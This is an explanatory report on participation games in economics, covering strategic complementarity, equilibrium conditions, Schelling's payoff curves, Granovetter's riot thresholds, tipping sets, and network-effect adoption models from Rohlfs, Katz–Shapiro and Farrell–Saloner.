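# Strategic complementarities in participation games: when the gain from joining depends on how many others join

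## The participation game and its incentive function

A participation game models a situation in which several people or firms each choose whether to take part or stay out. Each one's payoff depends on their own choice and on how many of the others take part. Economists, political scientists and biologists use such games to study the adoption of technologies, contributions to public goods, political protest, vaccination and bank runs. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Schelling (1973), gives a longer list that includes shovelling the sidewalk, keeping a dog on a leash and carrying a tow cable in the car.

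The central question about these games is whether the gain from taking part grows as more of the others take part. If it does, each person who joins can encourage others to join, and the same group may end up with everyone in or everyone out. If the gain shrinks, each new participant makes the next one less keen, and the group tends to settle with some people in and others out.

### From payoffs to one sequence of numbers

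Take n players, all in the same position. Each chooses 1 (take part) or 0 (stay out), without seeing what the others choose. Write A(k) for a player's payoff from taking part when k of the other players take part, and B(k) for the payoff from staying out when the same k take part. The incentive to participate is the difference:

D(k) = A(k) − B(k), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

Here k is the number of other players who take part. If m players take part in total, k is m − 1 for each participant and m for each outsider. Forgetting this difference is a common source of mistakes.

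A player who knows k joins if D(k) is positive and stays out if it is negative, so the signs of D determine what players do. The two separate lists of payoffs are needed only to work out how well off the players are. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) study D under the name "gain sequence" in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*.

All this assumes an aggregate externality, meaning that the others affect a player only through how many of them chose each action. Schelling gives an example where that fails. Everyone needs 100 watts to read by and owns a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half of one's own. In a circle, a person whose two neighbours have their lights on gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and can read. In a line, the people at the ends get only 90, so they switch off, which leaves the next people in with 90, and so on until the whole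 line is dark. The incentive depends on which people have their lights on, so it can't be written as a function of how many do.

### Externality and complementarity

An externality is present when the others' choices change a player's payoff, that is, when A(k) or B(k) varies with k. The externality is positive if these payoffs rise with k and negative if they fall. Strategic complementarity depends instead on the difference between the two payoffs, D(k), and holds when D(k) never falls as k grows. Strategic substitutability holds when D(k) never rises.

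Schelling comes close to this distinction without quite drawing it. He notes that you may care about my choice without needing to know it, as when you will drive whether or not I do but would like me off the road. You may also need to know my choice without caring which one I make, as when we meet and I could pass you on either side. He counted both as externalities. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) calls effects on payoffs "spillovers" and effects on the best choice strategic complementarity. Its players choose a level of effort rather than yes or no, and complementarity means that more effort by the others raises the return on a player's own extra effort. The condition D(k + 1) ≥ D(k) is the two-action version.

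The two ideas are easy to confuse because they coincide in many models. If the payoff from staying out is fixed regardless of what others do, then D(k) is A(k) minus a constant, and a positive externality among participants is the same as complementarity. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023), an analysis of how subsidies can steer such games, accordingly defines complementarity as an externality term that increases with the number of others who join. That definition is valid when the payoff from staying out is fixed, but not in general.

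Public goods are where it goes wrong, because outsiders benefit too. Suppose a project is worth b(i) to every player when i players contribute, and contributing costs c. A contributor who joins k others gets b(k + 1) − c, an outsider gets b(k), and so

D(k) = b(k + 1) − b(k) − c.

The externality is positive whenever b increases. D increases if each further contributor adds more than the last one did, decreases if each adds less, and is constant if each adds the same. For example, if every contributor adds 3 to everyone's payoff at a personal cost of 4, the externality is positive but D(k) = −1 for every k. Nobody joins and everybody gets 0, though each member of a group of four would get 12 − 4 = 8 if they all joined, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with several players.

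The incentive can also fall as participation rises, while the externality stays positive. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* treats the case in which each extra participant adds something, but less than the one before. Schelling's whalers are in a similar position because the more the others restrain their catch, the more whales are left for a captain who does not.

Conversely, a negative externality can go with complementarity. Most people would prefer their neighbours to be unarmed, but a person may want to carry a weapon because the neighbours do.

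The sign of an externality depends partly on which option is called the action. If we relabel staying out as the action, the gain from staying out when j others stay out is −D(n − 1 − j), so a four-player sequence of −3, −1, 1, 4 becomes −4, −1, 1, 3. A positive externality becomes a negative one, but the sequence still rises. Relabelling does not affect complementarity because complementarity describes whether players want to match each other.

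*Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009) uses this trick to build laboratory games with all four combinations of sign and slope. Pairs of subjects repeatedly chose numbers rather than yes or no, and the equilibrium payoff and the best joint payoff were the same in every version. Subjects cooperated significantly more, on average, when their choices were complements. So the slope of the incentive can affect how people behave even when these two payoffs do not change.

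### The equilibrium test

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is pure if every player picks a single action with certainty, and mixed if players choose at random with given probabilities.

For pure equilibria in a participation game the check is short. An outcome with m participants is an equilibrium if

D(m − 1) ≥ 0 and D(m) ≤ 0.

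The left-hand condition ensures that no participant gains by leaving, since each of them sees m − 1 others participating. The right-hand condition ensures that no outsider gains by joining. At m = 0 there are no participants, so only D(0) ≤ 0 applies, and at m = n only D(n − 1) ≥ 0 does.

Two facts follow directly. An equilibrium in which some but not all take part needs D to come down through zero, or at least touch it, between m − 1 and m. A strictly rising D never does that, so under strict complementarity the only possible pure equilibria are nobody and everybody. And with identical players there is always at least one pure equilibrium, whatever the shape of D. If D(0) ≤ 0, nobody joining is one. Otherwise, go up the sequence to the first k at which D(k) ≤ 0, and k participants is one; if no such k exists, everybody joining is. (Games with complementarities have a stronger property, a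 smallest and a largest equilibrium, which holds even when players differ.)

### Four players and three profiles

Four players face a public good of the kind described above. Contributing costs 4, and the project is worth 17 to each player if all four contribute. The three versions in the table differ only in how the project's value rises to 17 as the number of contributors increases.

| Profile | Worth to each player with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 participants | D(0), D(1), D(2), D(3) | Participants in a pure equilibrium |
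|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, 1, 4, 9, 17 | −3, −1, 1, 4 | 0 or 4 |
| Falling | 0, 8, 13, 16, 17 | 4, 1, −1, −3 | 2 |
| Hump-shaped | 0, 2, 9, 14, 17 | −2, 3, 1, −1 | 0 or 3 |

In all three versions the externality is positive, and by construction it adds up to the same amount.

In the game with a rising incentive function, a lone joiner loses 3, so nobody taking part is an equilibrium. If everybody takes part, a player who leaves loses 4, so that is an equilibrium too. Each player gets 0 in the first equilibrium and 13 in the second. When two players take part, each of them has only one other participant and would like to leave, while each outsider sees two participants and would like to join. The outcome from there depends on who moves first.

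There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every player joins with the same probability p. For players to be willing to randomise, joining and staying out must pay the same on average. The number of others who join follows a binomial distribution over three players, so the condition is

−3(1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) + 4p³ = 0,

which simplifies to p³ + 6p − 3 = 0 and gives p ≈ 0.48. It is a poor prediction of what people would do. At any higher probability joining is strictly better, and at any lower one staying out is. Peña and colleagues make this precise with a model of a large population in which whichever action does better spreads: a mixed equilibrium is stable there only if the average gain from joining turns from positive to negative as p passes it. At 0.48 it turns the other way, so the point serves as the divide between groups that drift towards nobody and groups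 that drift towards everybody.

Complementarity alone does not guarantee two equilibria. Cooper and John likewise note that in their own games it is necessary but not sufficient for several symmetric equilibria. Schelling's lighthouse is an example. Suppose the light costs 12, those who pay split the bill equally, and the light is worth 5 to each of four shipowners whether they pay or not. As the number of others who pay goes from 0 to 3, D is −7, −6, −4 and −3. It rises because each share of the bill shrinks as more owners pay, but it stays below zero. Nobody pays, although each owner would be better off by 2 if all four did.

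**Falling.** In a pure-strategy equilibrium, exactly two of the four players join. A third would lose 1 by joining, and either of the two would lose 1 by leaving. Any two players can be the ones who join, so there are six such equilibria. The two contributors get 9 each, while the two outsiders get 13 each. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player joins with a probability of about 0.52, and this equilibrium is stable.

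When D is hump-shaped, the first joiner loses 2, the second gains 3, the third gains 1 and the fourth loses 1. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, either nobody takes part or three players do. Because D rises and then falls, the game as a whole has neither complementarity nor substitutability. The group can get stuck at zero, as it can when D is rising, but if participation starts, it stops short of everyone, as it does when D is falling.

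Such humps are common when a project needs a minimum number of contributors. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) discusses a public good that is worth 1 to everyone if enough people contribute and 0 otherwise. With four players, a contribution cost of ¼ and a threshold of three contributors, D is −¼, −¼, ¾, −¼ as the number of other contributors rises from zero to three, because contributing is worthwhile only when exactly two others do. If all four are needed, the sequence is −¼, −¼, −¼, ¾, and the game has complementarity. If one is enough, it is ¾, −¼, −¼, −¼, and the game has substitutability.

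The hump-shaped profile has two symmetric mixed equilibria, at about 0.17 and 0.83, and only the higher is stable. Peña and colleagues show that the number of symmetric mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes along D or is smaller by an even number. One sign change, as in the rising and falling profiles, therefore means exactly one equilibrium of this kind, and two sign changes mean two or none. Peña and Nöldeke give a three-player example with none, in which D is 1, −¼, ½. The average gain from joining is positive at every p, so everybody ends up taking part in the population model. Yet an outcome with one participant also passes the pure test, since D(0) is positive and D(1) is negative. The two methods test for slightly different things, because the pure test lets identical players take different roles.

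With a cost of 4 and four beneficiaries, total payoff under full participation is 52 in every profile, and no other number of participants yields more. The equilibrium of the falling profile gives 44, as does the better equilibrium of the hump-shaped profile. Only the rising profile has an equilibrium that reaches 52, and it also has one in which nobody participates. Peña and Nöldeke prove a more general result for games where additional participants never hurt anybody and sometimes help, and where everybody does better when all participate than when none do. In these games, no stable symmetric equilibrium has more participation than the level that maximises the average payoff, though it may have less. This follows from the positive externality. The shape of D determines whether the best outcome can be sustained without outside help.

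### Investment, technology and teams

Three applications recur in this literature, each with its own interpretation of D(k). In investment, D(k) is a firm's return on a new project when k other firms also invest, minus what the money would earn elsewhere. In technology adoption, it is the value of a product to a user when k others also use it, minus its price and the value of the old product. Heal and Kunreuther call network externalities an obvious case of choices that reinforce each other. In team production, D(k) is what a member's own effort adds to their reward when k colleagues also work, minus the cost of the effort.

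Economists still write the problem this way. In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) study when shared news makes a bank run more likely, and the payoff difference depends on how many others act and on a state of the world. In their two-depositor example, the state is the bank's health, θ. Staying with the bank gives a payoff of θ if the other depositor stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, while running gives 0. The gain from staying is therefore D(0) = θ − 1 when the other runs and D(1) = θ when the other stays, and better health raises both equally. When θ is 1½, a depositor stays whatever the other does, and when θ is −½, a depositor runs whatever the other does. When θ is ½, each wants to do what the other does.

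Teams are the least clear-cut of the three. Potters and Suetens note that efforts in a team can be strategic complements or substitutes, depending on whether the members' skills complement or replace one another. In Cooper and John's version, where members contribute effort to one shared output, efforts are complements only if returns to total effort increase fast enough to outweigh the declining value members place on additional output.

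## 1973–1978: Schelling's payoff curves and Granovetter's thresholds

Schelling opens his article with the brain injury that Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered in 1969 when he was hit with a hockey stick. *Newsweek* reported that players would still not put on helmets because of vanity, fear of ridicule, and the belief that a helmet makes a player less effective. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear one, but "I don't—because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one, but Schelling notes that people who watched the Bruins on Boston television knew he had not.

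The players' reasons imply different incentives. If a helmet puts its wearer at a disadvantage however many others wear one, D(k) is negative for every k, and the league has to enforce its rule for ever. If ridicule is the only obstacle, it should fade as helmets spread. D(k) then turns positive at some point, and players would go on wearing helmets even if the league dropped the rule. Schelling does not settle which description fits hockey, but his diagrams separate the two. (He also notes that a rule can change the payoffs just by existing, since nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a compulsory batting helmet. He then leaves this aside.)

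### Two curves and the gap between them

In Schelling's diagram, each person chooses Left or Right. The horizontal axis shows how many other people choose Right, and the two curves show the payoffs from choosing Right and Left. If Right means taking part, the curves are A(k) and B(k), and D(k) is the height of the Right curve above the Left curve.

Schelling uses the diagram to extend the prisoner's dilemma from two people to many. Left gives a higher payoff than Right whatever the others do, so the Right curve always lies below the Left curve. Both curves rise because everybody gains when more of the others choose Right. The Right curve ends higher than the Left curve begins, so people would rather all choose Right than all choose Left.

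Schelling then asks how many people must choose Right together before they are better off than if everybody had chosen Left. He calls this number the smallest viable coalition and writes it k, but this section uses s because k already counts the others. In the four-player project, where each contributor adds 3 to everyone's payoff at a personal cost of 4, a lone contributor gets −1. Two contributors get 2 each, so s is 2. The two who stay out get 6 each, and Schelling expects the members of such a coalition to resent them.

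How s changes with the size of the population depends on the problem. If the coalition is paying for a lighthouse, the same number of shipowners can cover the bill however many others use the light for free. In a crowded harbour, s rises with the number of owners. Suppose the harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels are operating, and owners who join a scheme operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 have to join, so that 30 members and the 10 outsiders are operating at any time. With 120 owners, all of them have to join.

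### A dilemma with too few people

If the Right curve starts below the Left curve but rises more steeply and crosses it from below, D(k) is negative at first and positive later, and there are two equilibria, everybody on the Left and everybody on the Right. When both curves rise, everybody is better off at the Right equilibrium. Schelling thinks this is a much easier problem than the dilemma. Nobody has to enforce the better equilibrium once people reach it, and if people are choosing for the first time, it may be enough for everybody to expect the others to choose Right. But if people have already settled on Left, nobody wants to be the first to move.

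An invented example shows how close the two situations are. Suppose each person who chooses Right adds 1 to the payoff of everyone on the Left and 2 to the payoff of everyone else on the Right, but lowers their own payoff by 8.5. With k others on the Right, a person gets k from choosing Left and 2k − 8.5 from choosing Right, so the gain from choosing Right is D(k) = k − 8.5.

| People in the group | Payoff to each if all choose Right | D when all the others choose Right | Situation |
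|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | All Left is best for everybody |
| 8 | 5.5 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 29.5 | 10.5 | Two equilibria |

Every row uses the same payoff rule with a different number of people. The rows illustrate Schelling's argument that the many-person dilemma is a "truncated dual equilibrium", a game that would have two equilibria with more people but is "without enough people to carry themselves over the hump". In this example, groups of six to nine face the dilemma, and groups of ten or more have two equilibria.

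He states the argument's limits. It works when payoffs depend on absolute numbers. If they depend on proportions, such as the share of cars that carry some emergency equipment, adding people only stretches the diagram sideways and creates no new crossing. The argument also fails when the curves never converge. In the project with a gain of 3 and a cost of 4, D would still be −1 in a group of a thousand.

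Even the group of 20 has some features of the dilemma. If six people choose Right together, each gets 1.5, more than the 0 they would get if everybody chose Left. But an outsider who sees six people on the Right gets 6 by staying out and 3.5 by joining, so no one follows, and each of the six would gain by leaving. The same is true of coalitions of seven and eight. Once nine people commit to Right, an outsider gets 9.5 by joining and 9 by staying out, so the rest join.

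Schelling considers how the game changes when two organisations of equal size each decide for all of their own members. In the group of eight, this means two blocs of four. If the other bloc chooses Right, a bloc's members get 5.5 each from Right and 4 from Left. If the other bloc chooses Left, they get −2.5 from Right and 0 from Left. Each bloc wants to match the other, so the individuals' dilemma has become a game with two equilibria. With other curves, the blocs may still be in a dilemma, may both prefer Right whatever the other does, or may each want to do the opposite of the other.

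### Incentives that rise and then fall

Some of Schelling's payoff curves cross twice, so joining is worthwhile only when a moderate number of others join. Attending a committee meeting is pointless if it will not reach a quorum and unnecessary if the room is full, but over some range in between, one more person makes enough difference to be worth an afternoon. Spraying your garden with insecticide is a waste if no neighbour sprays, worthwhile if some do, and unnecessary if nearly all do, because few insects are left. A citizens' band radio is of little use when hardly anyone else owns one, and unnecessary when everybody else does, because you can borrow a friend's.

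In each case D(k) goes from negative to positive and back to negative as k rises, like the hump-shaped profile in the four-player example. The pure equilibria in that example have either no participants or three. Schelling's case also has two equilibria, one with no participants and one at the upper crossing.

Schelling judged stability informally, assuming that people drift towards whichever choice pays more. Bischi and Merlone (2009), in *Global Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*, modelled the process explicitly. In their model, some people on the worse-paying side switch in each period, and more switch when the gap is larger. When the Right curve crosses once from below, Schelling's conclusion holds at any speed of reaction. If the share choosing Right starts above the crossing, it rises steadily to one, and if it starts below, it falls to zero.

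When the incentive to join falls as participation rises, people who react fast and all at once overshoot. Drivers hear that the roads are jammed and stay at home, then hear that the roads are empty and all set out. One of Bischi and Merlone's examples has two crossings, at about 59 and 85 per cent participation. If participation starts at 90 per cent, it settles at the upper crossing. If it starts at 98 per cent, it ends at zero, because so many people leave at once that participation drops below the lower crossing. A rising D, by contrast, produces two equilibria and also makes the path to them predictable.

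### Schelling's other "complementarity"

In his 1973 article, Schelling uses the word "complementarity" differently from this report, for situations in which everybody is better off when the population is mixed. He calls the opposite "compatibility". Daylight saving is an example, because everyone is worse off when the population is split between two clocks than when all use the same one, whichever it is.

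Schelling's example of complementarity is a technology that lets parents choose the sex of a child. Nearly everyone would want the population to be about half boys and half girls, but a couple might want a child of the scarcer sex (strategic substitutes), a child of the majority sex (strategic complements), or always a girl (a D that never changes sign). Schelling's term describes how high the two payoff curves are in the middle of the diagram, whereas strategic complementarity depends on D, the gap between them. Complementarity in his sense can occur even when there are two bad equilibria, all boys and all girls.

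### When people differ

Schelling then drops the assumption that everyone has the same payoffs. For each number of people choosing Right, he asks how many would prefer Right given that number. He plots the answers as a curve of induced choices and adds a 45-degree line, on which the two numbers are equal.

If 30 per cent of people choose Right and, seeing this, 40 per cent would like to, the curve is above the line and more people move to Right. Where the curve is below the line, some of those on the Right want to leave. A crossing is therefore stable if the curve passes from above the line to below it, and unstable if it passes from below to above. With identical players and a D that rises through zero, the curve is a single step from nobody to everybody. The step crosses the line from below, and this crossing is the same as the unstable one in the payoff diagram.

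The induced-choice curve rises throughout if each person has some minimum number of others that makes Right worthwhile and no maximum. This condition, called single crossing, is weaker than strategic complementarity. A person's gain from choosing Right over Left, D, may go up and down as long as it does not turn negative again once it is positive. People then join in a fixed order, and nobody drops out as the numbers grow. If everybody has a maximum and no minimum, the curve falls. If some people have only a minimum and others only a maximum, the curve can rise or fall, and the people on the Right at 60 per cent need not include those who were there at 40 per cent.

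The curve records only whether each person prefers Right, not by how much, so we can use it to find equilibria but not to tell whether people are well off in them.

### A crowd of one hundred

Five years later, the sociologist Granovetter built a theory on the same curve. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He took the idea from Schelling's earlier work on racial segregation in neighbourhoods. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* cites an older precedent, Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of election forecasts, in which several different predictions could each come true because people believed them.

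Granovetter's main illustration is a riot. The chance of arrest falls as more people riot, and people differ in how much safety they need before they join. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

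If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but no one joins in because everyone else needs at least two people to go first. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original group as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two groups differ only in one person's threshold.

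The second crowd still has an equilibrium in which everybody riots. If all 100 were already rioting, even the person with threshold 99 would see enough others. What the replacement changed is the smallest equilibrium, which fell from 100 rioters to one. Granovetter's process starts from nobody and stops at the first resting point, so it always finds the smallest. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

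r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and participation grows until F first crosses the 45-degree line from above.

The fragility does not depend on an even spread of thresholds. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, keeping the mean at 25 per cent and varying only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just beyond that value it jumps to nearly 100. The curve F crosses the line three times when the spread is small, and at the critical spread the lower two crossings merge and vanish, leaving only the one near the top.

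Chance can have a similar effect. Suppose thresholds in a large city are evenly spread and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculates a 37 per cent chance that the crowd contains nobody with threshold 0, and a 14 per cent chance that it contains one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of such crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, so two cities with the same population could have quite different histories.

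Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everybody joins only if, for every number L from 0 up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. A group in which every member has a threshold of 1 fails this condition at L = 0, so nobody joins, even though each member would join after just one other person did.

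Macy and Evtushenko also question how fragile such crowds are. In Granovetter's model, people always join as soon as their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko let people err occasionally, joining a little too early or too late, or dropping out again. This made the results less sensitive to gaps in the thresholds, especially in larger groups, because an occasional early joiner can carry a riot past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it. The collapse from 100 rioters to one in Granovetter's example thus depends partly on the assumption that people never make mistakes.

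Thresholds are hard to observe before people act. Granovetter reports one early attempt to estimate them, a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from their characteristics in 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model beat ordinary regression only when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. Granovetter was cautious about even this result, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the study period.

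### Who has to move first

Granovetter offered thresholds as an alternative to game theory, which he thought dealt poorly with differing preferences and decisions spread over time. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) brought thresholds back into game theory by pointing out that a threshold is the point at which a player's payoff from joining overtakes the payoff from staying out. They then ask which players could move a group from the equilibrium in which nobody joins to the one in which everybody does. A tipping set is a group of players such that, once they are certain to join, the only equilibrium left is the one in which everybody joins.

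In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten players each get 4 by staying out and the number of others who join by joining. The gain from joining when k others join is therefore D(k) = k − 4, and any five players form a tipping set. In the four-player game where the incentive rises from −3 to −1, 1 and 4, any two players form one. Heal and Kunreuther also prove a general result for games in which each extra participant raises everybody's gain from joining by at least some fixed amount. In these games there is a tipping set whose size is at most slightly more than the largest loss anyone would suffer by joining alone, divided by that amount, plus one. (The formula they print has the sign of the loss reversed.) The number of people a government or a campaign has to win over therefore depends on the strength of the complementarity.

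Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Social Reinforcement*, show that if each player has the same effect on every other player, but some players have larger effects than others, the smallest tipping set consists of the players with the largest effects. A regulator could pay or persuade only those players.

In another ten-player example, one player's joining can bring in everyone else. Player i gets 0.91 × i by staying out and the number of other joiners by joining. If player 10 joins, player 1 gains by joining, since 1 exceeds 0.91. Player 2 then compares 2 with 1.82 and joins too, and so on through player 9. Heal and Kunreuther treat everybody joining as an equilibrium here, but with their numbers it narrowly fails to be one, because player 10 gets 9.1 by staying out and at most 9 by joining. Once player 10 stays out, the others leave one by one, from player 9 down. A binding promise to join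 from player 10 would bring in all the rest, and would leave player 10 only 0.1 worse off than staying out while the others join.

Researchers dispute whether real neighbourhoods tip in the way Schelling suggested. Heal and Kunreuther cite work by Card, Mas and Rothstein on American cities between 1970 and 2000, which found that white neighbourhoods became all-minority once the minority share passed a fairly low level. VoxEU's *The Tipping Point*, a column on the economist Easterly's test, concludes that neighbourhoods were still very segregated in 2000, but not because of tipping. It suggests that most white residents may simply have wanted segregation. The theory allows for both explanations, since people whose preferences do not depend on their neighbours can also end up living apart.

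### From crowds to neighbours

In these models everybody responds to the whole crowd. Granovetter recognized this limitation and let friends count double. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent who sees 48 rioters among 100 people stays out, but if 15 of the person's 20 friends are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. In his simulations, such ties usually reduced the riot of 100 people to a single rioter, while the crowd that had already stopped at one rioter rarely got beyond five or ten.

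In later models, people respond to their neighbours in a network instead of the whole crowd. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, distinguish two branches. In models that follow Morris (2000), people join once a given fraction of their neighbours has joined, while in those that follow Gagnon and Goyal (2017), they need a given number of neighbours. Their method covers both, and allows thresholds to differ from person to person. Starting with everybody in and repeatedly removing anyone with too few participating neighbours, until nobody else has to leave, gives the largest equilibrium. Starting with everybody out and letting people join as their thresholds are met gives the smallest.

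Schelling's reading lights are an example of this. When the readers sit in a line, the lights go out from the ends inwards, so even the largest equilibrium leaves everybody in the dark. In a circle nobody has to leave, so the largest equilibrium has everybody reading and the smallest has everybody in the dark.

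## From 1974: Adopting a technology that is worth more when others use it

Like Granovetter's rioters, who are safer in larger numbers, telephone subscribers wait for others to join, because a telephone is useless with nobody to call. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, worked out how this affects demand. He was an economist at Bell Laboratories, the Bell telephone system's research arm, and his main example was a video service that would start with no subscribers.

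Rohlfs assumes that nobody on the network ever loses when someone else joins. He calls a group an "equilibrium user set" if all its members want to subscribe at the going price and nobody outside it does. There are usually several such sets. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee 2011), the introduction to a reprint of the article, gives the example of four people who form two pairs, where each person wants to talk only to their partner. If the price is low enough, there are four equilibria: nobody subscribes, only the first pair does, only the second pair does, or everybody does.

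As in the later models of neighbours in a network, a network that starts full shrinks to the largest equilibrium, and one that starts empty grows to the smallest. From a starting point in between, the outcome can depend on whether people who want to join act before those who want to leave.

### The critical mass

The best-known part of the article covers the case where people care only about how many others subscribe. Let f be the share of a large population on the network, and let x be a person's valuation. Valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 (0 to 100 in Rohlfs's version). At price p, a person gains xf − p from joining and subscribes if this is positive. The gain rises with f, so the game has strategic complementarity.

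When a share f subscribes, the people who want to be on the network are those with x above p/f. They make up a share 1 − p/f of the population, and in equilibrium this share has to equal f:

f = 1 − p/f, or f(1 − f) = p.

At p = 0.16 the solutions are f = 0.2 and f = 0.8. The point f = 0 is also always an equilibrium, because nobody pays for a network with no one on it.

Suppose 30 per cent subscribe. Everyone with x above 0.53 wants the service, which is 47 per cent of the population. At 47 per cent, 66 per cent want it, then 76, then 79, and the share settles at 80. If 19 per cent subscribe, only 16 per cent want to, and at 16 per cent almost no one's valuation is high enough, so the network empties. The 20 per cent equilibrium is the critical mass. At a price of 0.09 the two equilibria are 10 and 90 per cent, and at 0.24 they are 40 and 60. Above 0.25 only the empty network remains, even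 though three-quarters of the population would pay a little more than 0.25 if everybody subscribed.

The 80 per cent equilibrium is still too small. If serving each subscriber also costs 0.16, the net benefit per head of population is 0.256 when 80 per cent subscribe and 0.34 when everyone does. The last people to join value the service at almost nothing, so only a price of zero would bring them in, but others value being able to reach them. Rohlfs therefore argued that the right price for a new subscriber may be below the cost of connecting them.

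### Launching a network

Rohlfs asks separately whether a service can pay its way once people use it and how to get people using it. The direct method is to give a chosen group free service for a limited time. He writes, "Half measures are worse than useless." In the four-player game with a rising incentive, any two players form a tipping set, so giving two of them free service brings in the other two permanently. Free service for only one player achieves nothing.

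Free service sometimes works better when it goes to people other than the keenest. At p = 0.16, giving it to the keenest 18 per cent fails because the network stays below the critical mass and nobody else joins. Giving it to the 18 per cent with valuations between 0.70 and 0.88 can succeed, because everyone with a valuation above 0.89 is then willing to pay. Once they have joined, 29 per cent of people are on the network and the share is growing. If they don't join before the offer ends, all the free users leave.

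A seller can also start with a low price and raise it. Suppose the price is always 0.2 times the share of subscribers. Anybody with x above 0.2 gains from joining at every size of network, so 80 per cent join, which brings the price to 0.16. The seller no longer needs to reach a critical mass, and no one who joined early has a reason to leave. Rohlfs shows that nobody drops out as long as the price does not rise faster, in proportion, than the number of subscribers. Schmalensee points out that all such plans assume the seller knows how valuations are distributed, which is extremely unrealistic for a new product.

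A temporary subsidy can change the final outcome only if more than one outcome is stable. *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (2014) explains that if the adoption process has a single equilibrium, adoption returns to it after any temporary subsidy ends, but if there are two stable equilibria, the subsidy only needs to push adoption past the boundary between them.

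Real callers want to reach particular people. Rohlfs thought this made a launch easier, since two friends can form a self-sufficient network, and he suggested that such pairs accounted for much of the telephone's early growth. When the population consists of separate groups, each has its own critical mass. Schmalensee notes that Facebook's launch at one university after another could have come from this part of Rohlfs's article.

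Sundararajan (2007), in *Local network effects and complex network structure*, models people for whom the value of adopting depends only on adoption by their own contacts. They know who their contacts are but not who their contacts' contacts are. Each person estimates how likely a contact is to adopt, and joins if their own valuation is above a threshold that depends on how many contacts they have. Several equilibria can exist, and everyone is at least as well off in one where a contact is more likely to adopt. The equilibrium with the highest probability of adoption is also the only symmetric one that no group could improve on by a deviation its members would stick to. This favours the highest equilibrium if people can talk to one another, but a seller can't count on thousands of strangers doing so.

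### Expectations that come true

A subscriber who can cancel next month needs to know only how many people use the service today, but someone buying a video recorder has to guess how many people will own a compatible one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) builds its model on this guess. Buyers form a shared expectation of the size of each firm's network, the firms choose how much to sell, and the outcome is an equilibrium only if the expectation proves correct. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product expected to have y users, where r differs between buyers and v rises with y at a decreasing rate.

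If all the firms' products work together, there is only one network and, as with Schelling's lighthouse, exactly one equilibrium despite the complementarity. Unlike in Rohlfs' model, some people would buy even with no other users, so the market cannot be stuck at zero. Because v flattens out, expected and actual sales coincide at only one level.

If the products are incompatible, there can be several equilibria. In a hypothetical example, two firms produce at no cost, the most eager buyer would pay 1 for a product nobody else uses, and a network of y buyers adds 2√y to what each buyer will pay.

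| Products and expectations | Sales of firms 1 and 2 | Profits of firms 1 and 2 | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, equal networks expected | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Incompatible, firm 1 expected to dominate | 1.87 and 0 | 3.48 and 0 | 1.74 |
| Compatible | 1.48 and 1.48 | 2.19 and 2.19 | 4.38 |

The first two rows differ only in what buyers expect. If firm 1 is dominant, it loses 1.29 when the products become compatible, although the two firms together gain 0.90 and buyers gain 2.64. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while weak firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when its cost exceeds its benefit. The firms' joint incentive to make their products compatible is smaller than the social incentive.

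### Leaving an old standard

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with a standard when a better one is available. They found that it can't if the firms are identical and know one another's preferences.

The reason is that each firm can predict how later ones will react. Suppose four firms choose in turn, and a firm that switches gains −3, −1, 1 or 4 when zero, one, two or three others switch, while a firm that keeps the old standard gets 0. The fourth firm switches if at least two others have. The third therefore switches if at least one has, since the fourth will then follow and the third will gain at least 1. The second switches whatever the first did, because it knows the other two will follow. The first then expects everyone else to switch, so it switches too and gains 4. But if the firms choose at the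 same time, nobody switching is an equilibrium.

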